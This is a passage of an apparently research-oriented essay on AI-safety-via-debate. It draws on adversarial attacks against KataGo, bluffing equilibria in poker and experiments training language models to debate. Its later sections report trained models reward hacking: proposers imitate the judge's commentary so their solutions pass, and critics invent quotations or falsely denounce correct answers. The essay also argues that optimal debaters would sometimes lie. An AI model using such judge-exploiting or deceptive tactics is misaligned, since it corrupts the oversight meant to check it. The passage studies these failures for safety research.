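The most recent account of the flaw by someone who works on KataGo is an article Go Magic published in March 2026, based on a podcast interview with Wu. Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that from a research perspective the problem is "still unsolved". Rings can combine with so many other features, such as the number of liberties on each side or several groups fighting at once, that some combination will always be missing from the training data. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples. The interview may be much older than the article, since the host says the original research came out "a year or two ago".

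KataGo has kept improving in other respects. Its training site, KataGo Distributed Training, lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, and by mid-2026 volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games. The site calculates ratings only from games between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the site. These ratings don't measure whether the new networks resist attack. KataGo has also released transformer networks, according to *Transformers are here*, a note from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. The 2024 transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that using a transformer alone removes the flaw, though Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on the 2026 networks.

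### What the attacks imply for debaters

Self-play left KataGo very far from optimal play, even with an exact score, a powerful search and years of training. AI debaters would have a reward that is harder to obtain and less reliable, so there is no reason to expect them to do better.

In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater that lies on a share $p$ of the questions has an exploitability of at least $p/5$, meaning that its probability of winning against the strongest opponent is at least $p/5$ lower than optimal play would guarantee. At ten million visits, KataGo won 28% of games against its attacker instead of the 50% that optimal play would guarantee, a shortfall of 0.22. A debater with a shortfall that large could lie on every question, since the minimum exploitability at $p=1$ is only 0.2. Debaters may be less exploitable than KataGo.

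Self-play results could also look good even if the debaters had a serious blind spot. Two copies of KataGo both misjudge rings, but neither tries to trap the other in one, so the flaw hardly affects their games. Two copies of a debater might both miss a certain kind of statistical error. If one made that error by accident, the other would not point it out to the judge.

Researchers could look for such blind spots in the same way, by freezing a trained debater and training a newcomer to beat it. Interpreting the result would be harder than in Go. There, the rules prove that the attacker won, and its losses to novices show that it is not simply a better player. In debate, the verdict shows only that the judge preferred the newcomer. Suppose a trained debater argues that a drug works, and the newcomer replies that the main trial counted some patients twice. The debater has no good answer, and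 the judge sides with the newcomer. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Why the newcomer won | Did the trial count patients twice? | Would a good honest reply have changed the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer found a real error | Yes | No, unless the judge is unreliable |
| The trained debater has a blind spot | No | Yes |
| The newcomer exploited the judge | No | No |

In Go, the attacking programs' losses to weak players showed that they had beaten superhuman programs by exploiting flaws. Losing to weak debaters would not show the same about a newcomer who beat a trained debater. A newcomer who knew a lot about drug trials and nothing else could win a debate on that subject honestly and lose to almost anyone on other subjects.

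Researchers need questions with known answers to tell the first explanation from the other two. If the newcomer keeps winning with claims they know to be false, something is wrong with either the trained debater or the judge. To find out which, they could go back to the newcomer's decisive statement and let other people or models try to answer it, much as the Go expert looked for the move that would have saved the ring. If a reply wins the judge over, the trained debater missed something. If nobody finds one, the judge may be at fault, or the right reply may just be hard to find. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and a debater that withstands attack on questions with known answers could still have blind spots elsewhere.

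Repairing the debater would carry a risk that does not arise in Go. When KataGo trains on games it lost to an attacker, it correctly learns from the results which moves led to defeat. If a debater trains against a new opponent that exploits the judge, the easiest way to win more often may be to copy the trick. The debater would become less exploitable, because its play would be closer to optimal under that judge, but also less honest.

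### How much the attackers depended on special access

Wang and colleagues' attacker played against a fixed version of KataGo and could query KataGo's network at every step of its search, advantages that an opponent in training would not have. In self-play both sides keep learning, so a debater that starts losing to a trick also starts learning to counter it. This makes a long, specialised attack less likely to develop during training. The protection is weaker after release, when the model no longer changes and others can study it for as long as they like. The Go expert needed only game records to learn the cyclic attack, without querying KataGo's network.

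Wang and colleagues also expect self-play to remove most exploits that are easy to find, because a program that finds one will use it until its copies learn to defend against it. The evidence largely supports them. Simple scripted attacks, such as playing along the edges or mirroring the opponent's moves, rarely worked against KataGo once it had even four visits of search. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the cyclic flaw before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. The passing exploit is a partial exception. Finding it took only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, but it worked only against KataGo with very little or no search.

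It is less clear whether the exploits that remain in debate would be as well hidden. The cyclic attack takes well over 100 moves to set up, and most of them look like mistakes, so a program trained to win ordinary games has no reason to explore it. A debate may last only a few turns, and a misleading argument can work in a single statement. Self-play should find such short tricks more often, and debaters should then learn to answer them if the judge accepts the answer. But a debater has far more possible statements than a Go player has moves, so many tricks could go untried for a long time.

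A human judge could also provide a safeguard that Go lacks. Under the rules of Go, the attacker wins even when a beginner can see the trap, but a debate judge who notices an obvious flaw in an argument can reject it without waiting for the opponent to object. On questions too hard for the judge to check alone, the trained opponent still has to find the flaw.

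## What poker shows about hidden information and bluffing

A perfect Go player could play the same way every time and do no worse if its opponents studied its strategy in advance. In poker, if a player bets only with good cards, opponents soon learn to fold whenever that player bets. Optimal poker play therefore has to be random and include some bluffs, which are bets made with cards that would probably lose if the opponent called. Debaters may also know things that their opponents can't check, and to that extent debate is closer to poker than to Go. Self-play might then bring debaters close to optimal play, as Irving and colleagues hoped, but also teach them to bluff.

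This problem can also arise without cards. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives the example of a penalty kick in football. Both players can see the ball and the goal, but each has to commit before seeing what the other does, so a striker who always shoots to the same side is easy to stop. Schmid reports a proof linking players' uncertainty about the state of a game to the number of different actions that optimal play may have to mix.

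### Kuhn poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, analysed a game small enough to solve by hand. People usually thought of bluffing as psychology, and he wanted to show that game theory covers it. The rules are:

1. Alice and Bob each put one unit into the pot and receive one card from a deck of three: a jack, a queen and a king. The third card stays face down.
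2. Alice acts first. She can bet one more unit or check, which means betting nothing.
3. If Alice bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching her bet.
4. If Alice checks, Bob can check too, or he can bet, in which case Alice folds or calls.
5. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

A player should never fold a king or call with a jack. Alice gains nothing by betting a queen, because Bob would fold a jack and call with a king. It is harder to decide how often to bet a jack, which can win only if the other player folds.

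*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) lists every equilibrium of Kuhn poker. Alice has a family of optimal strategies. She picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3, bets a jack with probability $\alpha$ and a king with probability $3\alpha$, and always checks a queen. If Bob then bets, she calls with the queen with probability $\alpha + 1/3$. Bob has just one optimal strategy. With a queen he calls a bet a third of the time, and with a jack he bets a third of the time after Alice checks. When both play optimally, Alice loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand because she has to act first, the value given in *The Curvature Shadow* (2026).

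Alice bets with three kings for every jack because, at this ratio, Bob loses the same amount on average whether he calls or folds with a queen. If he folds, he loses 1. If he calls, he wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If Alice has a jack with probability $p$ when she bets, calling is worth $2p - 2(1-p)$ on average, which equals −1 exactly when $p = 1/4$. If she bluffed more often, he should always call, and if she bluffed less often, he should always fold.

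Bob can likewise call just often enough that Alice does equally well by betting or checking a jack. If she checks, she loses 1. If she bets, she loses 2 to a king. Against a queen, she wins 1 when Bob folds and loses 2 when he calls, so she breaks even if he calls a third of the time. Bob is equally likely to hold either card, so betting the jack also loses 1 on average.

Now suppose that Alice bets every king, calls with a queen two thirds of the time after checking, and changes only how often she bluffs:

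| How often Alice bets a jack | Bob's best reply with a queen | Alice's average result against it | Alice's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time in three | Calling and folding do equally well | −1/18 | 0 |
| Never | Always fold | −2/18 | 1/18 |
| Always | Always call | −5/18 | 4/18 |

Against the optimal Bob, who calls with a third of his queens, Alice loses exactly 1/18 in all three cases, so even millions of hands against him would not reveal that two of these strategies are flawed. To profit from the flaws, Bob has to leave his own optimal strategy, which makes him exploitable too. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a program to exploit such flaws by giving it the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Kuhn poker, the program won about 0.38 units per hand from a set of flawed players it had trained against, while a similar program trained only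 against versions of itself won about 0.03.

Alice can stop bluffing without reducing her expected winnings if she also stops betting her kings ($\alpha = 0$), but Bob needs to bluff. If he never bets a jack, Alice can safely fold her queen whenever he bets, and by betting all her kings she turns her average loss of 1/18 of a unit per hand into a gain of 1/18. Bob can't make up for this with his other cards. His advantage in this game therefore depends on bluffing, and refusing to bluff costs him 1/9 of a unit per hand.

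### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Nobody has to teach a poker program to bluff. Most of the strong ones learned it through counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play that keeps track of how much better each alternative would have done. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, a toolkit for poker research, set out the procedure:

1. **Start with any strategy for both players.** For example, both might choose at random everywhere. The program stores a separate set of probabilities for each decision point, meaning everything that a player can see at that moment: their own cards and the betting so far.
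2. **Work out what each action was worth.** The program goes through the whole game tree and calculates the average result of each action at each decision point, with both players otherwise following their current strategies. It weights these results by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead there, as if the player had been trying to reach that point. This "what if" is the counterfactual part.
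3. **Update the regrets.** An action's regret is its value minus the value of the current strategy at that point. The program adds it to a running total.
4. **Choose the next strategy in proportion to the positive totals.** If $R^T_+(a\mid I)$ is the total regret for action $a$ at decision point $I$ after $T$ rounds, with negative totals counted as zero, the new probability is

$$\sigma^{T+1}(a\mid I)=\frac{R^{T}_+(a\mid I)}{\sum_{a'}R^{T}_+(a'\mid I)}$$

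If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

5. **Repeat many times and keep the average.** The finished strategy is the average over all rounds, in which a round counts for more at decision points that the player's own strategy was more likely to reach.

The first rounds of Kuhn poker show how a bluff emerges. Take Alice's decision with a jack, when both players start by choosing at random and update at the same time. (The weight for the deal is the same in every row, so it is left out.)

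| Round | Chance that Alice bets the jack | Result if she bets | Result if she checks | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | | | | |

In round 1, Bob plays at random and folds half the time, even with a king. Bluffing therefore looks much better than checking, and Alice switches to bluffing every time. Meanwhile, Bob has learned to call with both queens and kings, so her bluff always loses 2 in round 2. Based on the totals, her chance of bluffing is then 37.5%, which is close to the optimal range. That chance keeps rising and falling in later rounds, which is why the average matters.

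The average strategy approaches equilibrium for two reasons. First, choosing actions in proportion to their positive regret keeps total regret from growing quickly, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero at every decision point. Second, the regrets at these points together limit how much better any complete strategy could have done in hindsight.

The rest follows from the game being zero-sum. Suppose Alice has averaged $u$ per hand over all the rounds, so Bob has averaged $-u$, and neither could have earned more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ extra per hand with any fixed strategy. A fixed strategy has the same average result against each of Bob's past versions in turn as it has against the average Bob. So no strategy can win more than $u+\varepsilon$ per hand against the average Bob, and by the same reasoning no strategy can hold the average Alice below $u-\varepsilon$. The value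 of the game lies between these two numbers, so neither average strategy has an exploitability above $2\varepsilon$. The argument would fail if both players could gain together, because Bob's average would no longer be the negative of Alice's.

This method has a much better worst-case guarantee than fictitious play. In any game, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the upper limit on $\varepsilon$. But the guarantee from Li, Xu and colleagues also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the number of decision points, and the program must store probabilities for each one. A debater's decision points include every possible exchange of statements, so the proof is of little direct use for debate.

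Neural networks don't need the table, but the proof doesn't apply to them. Li, Xu and colleagues also trained a network to play no-limit hold'em by ordinary reinforcement learning, with several ways of choosing its opponents. It reached an Elo rating of 1,033 when it played only itself and 1,597 when it played a small pool of its best earlier versions. They attribute the difference to the tendency of simple self-play to cycle through the same strategies. Two other methods with several opponents did worse than playing only itself, perhaps because they needed more data. These ratings don't directly measure exploitability.

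### How exploitable poker programs are

Poker is the best evidence that self-play can come very close to optimal play in a game that people take seriously. In heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form with fixed bet sizes, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that a program named Cepheus essentially solved this form of the game in 2015. Cepheus used a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage.

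No-limit hold'em is a much bigger game, with more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Until about 2016, the leading programs solved a simplified version in which similar hands counted as the same hand and players could choose from only a few bet sizes. In a real game, the programs looked up the closest matching situation in the simplified version. Researchers could compare such programs by playing them against each other, but couldn't tell how far any of them was from optimal play.

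Lisý and Bowling's answer was an attacker that they called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy, and works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats all the private cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities. If the program would make a certain bet twice as often with aces as with sevens, the bet makes aces twice as likely relative to sevens as before.
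3. It then picks the action that would earn most if the program either folded at once or nobody bet again for the rest of the hand.

This strategy is crude because it looks only one action ahead. But the attacker plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On this scale, professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, and Libratus beat its human opponents by 147.

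| Program | Result for local best response |
|---|---|
| Slumbot (2016) | Wins 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | Wins 3,302 |
| A program that tells all hands apart but knows few bet sizes | Wins 2,403 |
| Folding every hand | Wins 750 |
| DeepStack (2017) | Loses at least 350 |
| The *OpenHoldem* neural network (2020) | Loses 336 |
| Kubíček and colleagues' program (2026) | Loses 1,623 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Against a worst-case opponent, each would have lost at least four times as much as a player who folded every hand. Much of the loss came from the programs treating different hands as the same. Even when the opponent could only fold or call, it won 522 from Slumbot and 407 from Act1. A program that told all hands apart did better, but it lost heavily when the opponent used bet sizes it had not prepared for.

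Slumbot had narrowly beaten Act1 in the competition. Moravčík and colleagues, who built DeepStack, describe the two as statistically indistinguishable head to head but about 1,300 apart in exploitability. The gap is nearer 700 if we compare the most damaging attack found on each, and because these attacks give only lower bounds on exploitability, the true gap could be different again. Still, they are right that programs that tie with each other can differ greatly in exploitability.

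These numbers describe programs that are now about ten years old. Unlike earlier programs, DeepStack did not reduce the whole game to a simplified version. It recalculated its strategy at each decision, using a neural network to estimate what would happen later in the game. Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method can get arbitrarily close to equilibrium if the network is accurate enough and the calculation runs long enough. To play at human speed, though, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes when looking ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that the proof does not hold with that shortcut.

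Local best response loses to the later programs, but this is only weak evidence that they have low exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested it on the program with few bet sizes while restricting it to those same sizes. In this case they could also calculate the true best response, which won 90 per hand, while local best response lost 536. A failed attack may therefore show only that the attacker plays badly, as with the chess attacker that never won a game against AlphaZero's replica.

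Kubíček and colleagues trained the newest of these programs by self-play for four days on a single graphics processor, using magnetic mirror descent extended to bets of any size. Over 900,000 hands against a recent version of Slumbot, it finished 13.5 ahead with a margin of error of 36.7, which is effectively a draw. That is impressive for so little computing, but neither this result nor the attacker's loss of 1,623 shows how much a clever opponent could win against it.

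Other recent work has the same gap. *BluffJAX* (2026), a software library for games with hidden information, compares the exploitability of current algorithms on Kuhn poker and on Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, but tests full hold'em only through head-to-head play. An attacker trained to exploit a particular program, as in the work on KataGo, would be more informative than local best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes such attackers in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits hidden in everyone's hands. The attackers earned about 1 unit per round against an early version of a self-play program and about 0.25 against later versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Self-play had removed most, but not all, of the weaknesses these attackers could find. Some of the games had three players, so the theory for two-player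 zero-sum games does not fully apply.

### Bluffs and uncheckable claims in debate

Irving and colleagues recognised that debate partly resembles a game with hidden information because real debaters have limits. If Alice says she has run through a long calculation and found no error, Bob may have no way to tell whether that is true, so her calculation is as hidden from him as a card in poker. Irving and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by letting each debater read the other's internal activations. They also suggest having both debaters speak at the same time, which would remove the advantage of speaking last but add hidden information, since each would have to guess what the other was about to say.

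They also say that debaters can show the judge parts of a document or picture too big to examine in full, but that this works only if the parts are genuine. If two people argue over whether a coin landed heads and nobody reveals the coin, the debate is useless.

The best reply to the worry about bluffing comes from the debate game about a hidden picture of a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal only one pixel, but that is enough to keep both honest about every pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can treat that as an admission that she told the truth. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye, and Bob answers that it is a blade of grass. She points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to make something up about those pixels too, and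 eventually they disagree about one that she can reveal.

Bob can catch a false claim in this game because he sees the same picture as Alice. Irving and colleagues do not work out what happens when he can't tell whether a claim is false, but a small game with invented numbers suggests an answer. Alice looks for evidence and finds it half the time. Bob doesn't know whether she has found any. She can tell the judge that she has, and Bob can then let the claim pass or use up his remaining words to demand proof. Alice's chances of winning are:

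| | Bob lets it pass | Bob demands proof |
|---|---|---|
| Alice claims evidence and has it | 70% | 90% |
| Alice claims evidence and has none | 70% | 10% |
| Alice makes no claim | 40% | 40% |

Optimal play here looks like Kuhn poker. Alice always claims evidence when she has it, and lies one time in three when she doesn't. Bob demands proof half the time. A quarter of her claims are then false, which makes Bob indifferent between demanding proof and letting a claim pass. Alice wins 60% of debates. If she never lied, Bob could let every claim pass and hold her to 55%. He could stop her lying by always demanding proof, but he would then waste so many words on true claims that she would win 65%. Perfect self-play would therefore produce an Alice who lies in one debate out of six, even though the judge gets at most one in ten checked claims wrong.

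The result depends on what Bob knows and what he loses by challenging a true claim. If he could tell which claims were false, he would demand proof of only those. Lying would then win 10% of the time, compared with 40% for staying silent, so she would stop lying, as in the picture game. She would also stop if Bob lost nothing by demanding proof of a true claim. The possibility of being exposed therefore deters her only if Bob has a good enough reason to check.

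Real debaters probably fall somewhere between these cases. Two copies of one model were trained on the same data, so Bob has most of the information Alice has, whereas poker players receive different cards. But he can't see the work she did for this debate, such as which papers she checked or how far she got with a proof, and neither copy can check a claim that is beyond both of them. A critic that fabricates a flaw in an answer, as trained critics have sometimes done, is bluffing in a similar way, because the tactic works only if nobody exposes it in time.

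Demanding proof does not help when none is possible, as with the coin. Alice would then claim to have evidence in every debate, as long as the judge gave the claim any weight. The judge could remove this incentive by ignoring all claims that nobody can check. But that would mean ignoring true claims too, and an honest debater who was right for reasons it could not show would be unable to use those reasons to win.

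## What happened when language models were trained to debate

Researchers have used self-play to train language models on games whose rules determine the winner and on debates where a judge picks the winner. Comparing the two helps show which difficulties come from self-play and which come from the judge.

### Games with fixed rules

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides, with a prompt specifying which side it was on. It wrote its reasoning before each move and learned only from the final result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training made the text it had written as the winner more likely and the text it had written as the loser less likely.

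The two sides of a game often have unequal chances. In Kuhn poker, for example, the player who acts second has a small advantage. To avoid rewarding the network for its seat instead of its play, the researchers kept a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and side $p$. They then trained on the difference between the latest result $R_p$ and that average:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

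Without this correction, the network soon stopped reasoning. The text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on unrelated tests also fell.

With the correction, self-play improved scores on eight tests unrelated to the games, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | After self-play | After imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model |
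|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

The gains were large for the three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and small for the other two. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score from 34.0 to 43.4. A three-card game can't teach much mathematics, so self-play probably taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. For instance, it learned to work through decisions case by case in the games, and then did the same with mathematical problems.

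Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. Self-play produces a rate like that whether both sides improve together or neither improves, so only the outside tests could show progress.

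Self-play can therefore improve a language model when the reward is reliable. The best 4-billion-parameter model won 54% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 21.5%. This doesn't show that these models came close to optimal play, because a model can bluff far too often and still have a good win rate against one opponent.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt by the AI company Anthropic to train debaters by self-play. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 argued for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge could not read. Neither copy saw the other's argument. Each earned more reward the further the judge leaned towards its answer, and the judge learned at the same time from the correct answers.

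The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. This gain came from training the judge. The debaters became more convincing, but hearing stronger debaters did not clearly make any given judge more accurate.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find that link. They used similar questions about short stories, but kept the judge fixed. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained on human verdicts so that its confidence would match its accuracy. The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a much smaller model. One defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each gave two speeches and could quote the story to the judge.

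The debaters first imitated transcripts of earlier debates and then learned from their own:

1. Two copies debated a question. Whenever the copy in training had to speak, it produced two alternative speeches.
2. The debate continued from each alternative to the end, and the judge stated its confidence in that debater's answer. The average confidence at the end of a branch, $r$, was the value of the speech that began it.
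3. Training moved the model towards preferring speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-7\,(r(y_0)-r(y_1))}}$$

If the judge's average confidence was 70% after one speech and 50% after the other, the model learned to prefer the first speech about 80% of the time. The larger the difference in confidence, the more it affected training.

The final debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, though their training did not reward them for making the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants, who face no opponent, in the same way. The consultants also learned to persuade the judge more often, about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not rise.

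Debaters and consultants also learned different habits. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did better with the trained judge also did better with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned worked only on the judge used in training. This is good evidence that facing an opponent discourages models from exploiting the judge, at least with the models tested.

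This result is weaker evidence for the reason Irving and colleagues gave, that a debater who lies will face an opponent who can refute the lie. Averaged over all of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates, compared with 75% when it read two consultants' cases side by side, though neither consultant had seen the other's case. Verdicts were equally accurate when each debater gave only one speech and could not reply. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers, and little came from refutation.

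The judge was also a stronger model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it did not have access to the story. Debate is meant for the opposite case, where the debaters are more capable than the judge.

### Proposers who choose their own answers

In these experiments the researchers assigned the debaters' answers, so training could improve only their arguments. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of research, identified this as the main gap. Debate had helped supervisors choose the right answer, but nobody had shown that it could train models to give more accurate answers themselves.

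Wells and colleagues tried training language models to debate in 2026, in work that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares with its own. A proposer solved a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether to accept it. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. In the shorter version, the debate ended with the critic's attack. In the longer version, the proposer could reply, and then the critic had the last word.

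For comparison, Wells and colleagues trained a proposer with the same judge but no critic. They expected this to set a floor for performance, because a weak, unaided judge would often reward wrong solutions. Training on the correct answers themselves served as a ceiling.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate fell between the floor and the ceiling, as the researchers had predicted. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could recognise nearly all correct solutions from the start, so a critic could add little.

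The critic learned to exploit the judge by condemning solutions as incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotive language, whether or not anything was wrong with them. In the longer debates, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly. The proposer could still improve because the judge remained more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one.

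The rules of the game explain much of this. The critic earned a reward for every rejection, even of a correct solution, and faced no penalty for a false accusation. It also spoke last. Better self-play would not have fixed this, because an optimal critic under these rules would use the same tricks if they worked.

The rise in accuracy is encouraging but doesn't establish much about debate itself. The researchers compared one run of each method, and they had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the proposer without a critic.

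### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better, and judge exploitation is one form of it. The experiment was like Wells and colleagues' but used stronger models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

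A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not learn during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it. Training worked as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution. The critic reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
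2. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
3. For each problem, training picks one speech at random and generates several alternatives to it. Each alternative leads to its own verdict, so the model learns which of them did best in the same situation.

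As in the earlier experiment, the researchers compared debate against two alternatives, a proposer that faced the judge alone and a proposer trained on the correct answers. Otherwise, they used the correct answers only to measure results on problems held back from training.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

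Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. More important in practice, accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, while without a critic it peaked and then fell. Stopping training at the peak would avoid the fall, but finding the peak requires correct answers, which nobody has for the questions people want to use debate on.

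Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share $p$ of all answers is correct and the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the coefficient equals

$$(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

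Accuracy alone could hide the proposer's exploitation of the judge. If three quarters of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 95% of both correct and incorrect answers, the judge is right 72.5% of the time, but its coefficient is 0. Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily during training even as the proposer's reward rose, but it remained stable for much longer when a critic was included.

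Without a critic, the proposer learned some crude tricks. It added passages to its solutions that imitated the judge's own commentary, as though the solution had already passed. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and asserted steps with great authority. The judge checked less and less, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Debaters trained against a critic still skipped steps and sometimes called the problem flawed, but they did not learn to imitate the judge.

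Kenton and colleagues tested two simpler changes, but neither worked as well as adding a critic. When the judge saw two solutions at once and was asked which was better, the proposer exploited the judge even sooner. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper.

The lead of 2 percentage points is less certain than the difference in how accuracy held up. It comes from three runs without a critic, four runs of debate and one run with correct answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

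Some of the extra stability may also come from slower training. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer should take longer to learn tricks. Slower training alone would not obviously raise the peak, although a lower learning rate sometimes can.

### Weaker judges and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge could now hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on the debaters. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest when there was no critic. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic but no reply. In early experiments with the stronger judge, adding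 a reply showed no benefit.

This result suggests that replies matter more than they did in the work of Elasky and colleagues, who found that removing them made no difference to verdicts. But their debaters were not being trained, and they left open whether speeches that do not change verdicts could still be useful for training. A reply can change what the critic learns, because a false accusation is riskier when the proposer can answer it.

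The debaters' behavior did not improve much. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, it wrote in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and the solutions improved.

A critic may also fail to convince the judge even when it is right. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the correct answers. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well, but one rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. The critic could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because critiques seldom changed them.

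### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the proposer received instructions to give a wrong answer. At first it followed them, sometimes even mentioning the instructions in its solution. During training it learned to ignore them and solve the problem, and its accuracy reached about the same peak as before. When the critic also had instructions to mislead, the weakened judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer still became about as accurate as usual.

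Correct answers therefore received more reward than deliberate errors, as the argument for debate requires. But the proposer without a critic also learned to ignore its instructions to be wrong, so this was not due to debate alone. The test was also easy, because a model told to be wrong can get more reward by disobeying. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change, and Kenton and colleagues left that case for later work.

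### How tricks spread

The proposer's skill at exploiting the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. When it trained on correct answers, its reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Using only a fifth of the problems widened the gap in both cases, but far more with correct answers.

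Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others, whereas solving a problem requires skills specific to it. If so, even if the judge can be fooled on only a small share of problems, a proposer could learn to use the same tricks on all of them.

### Cross-play between saved debaters

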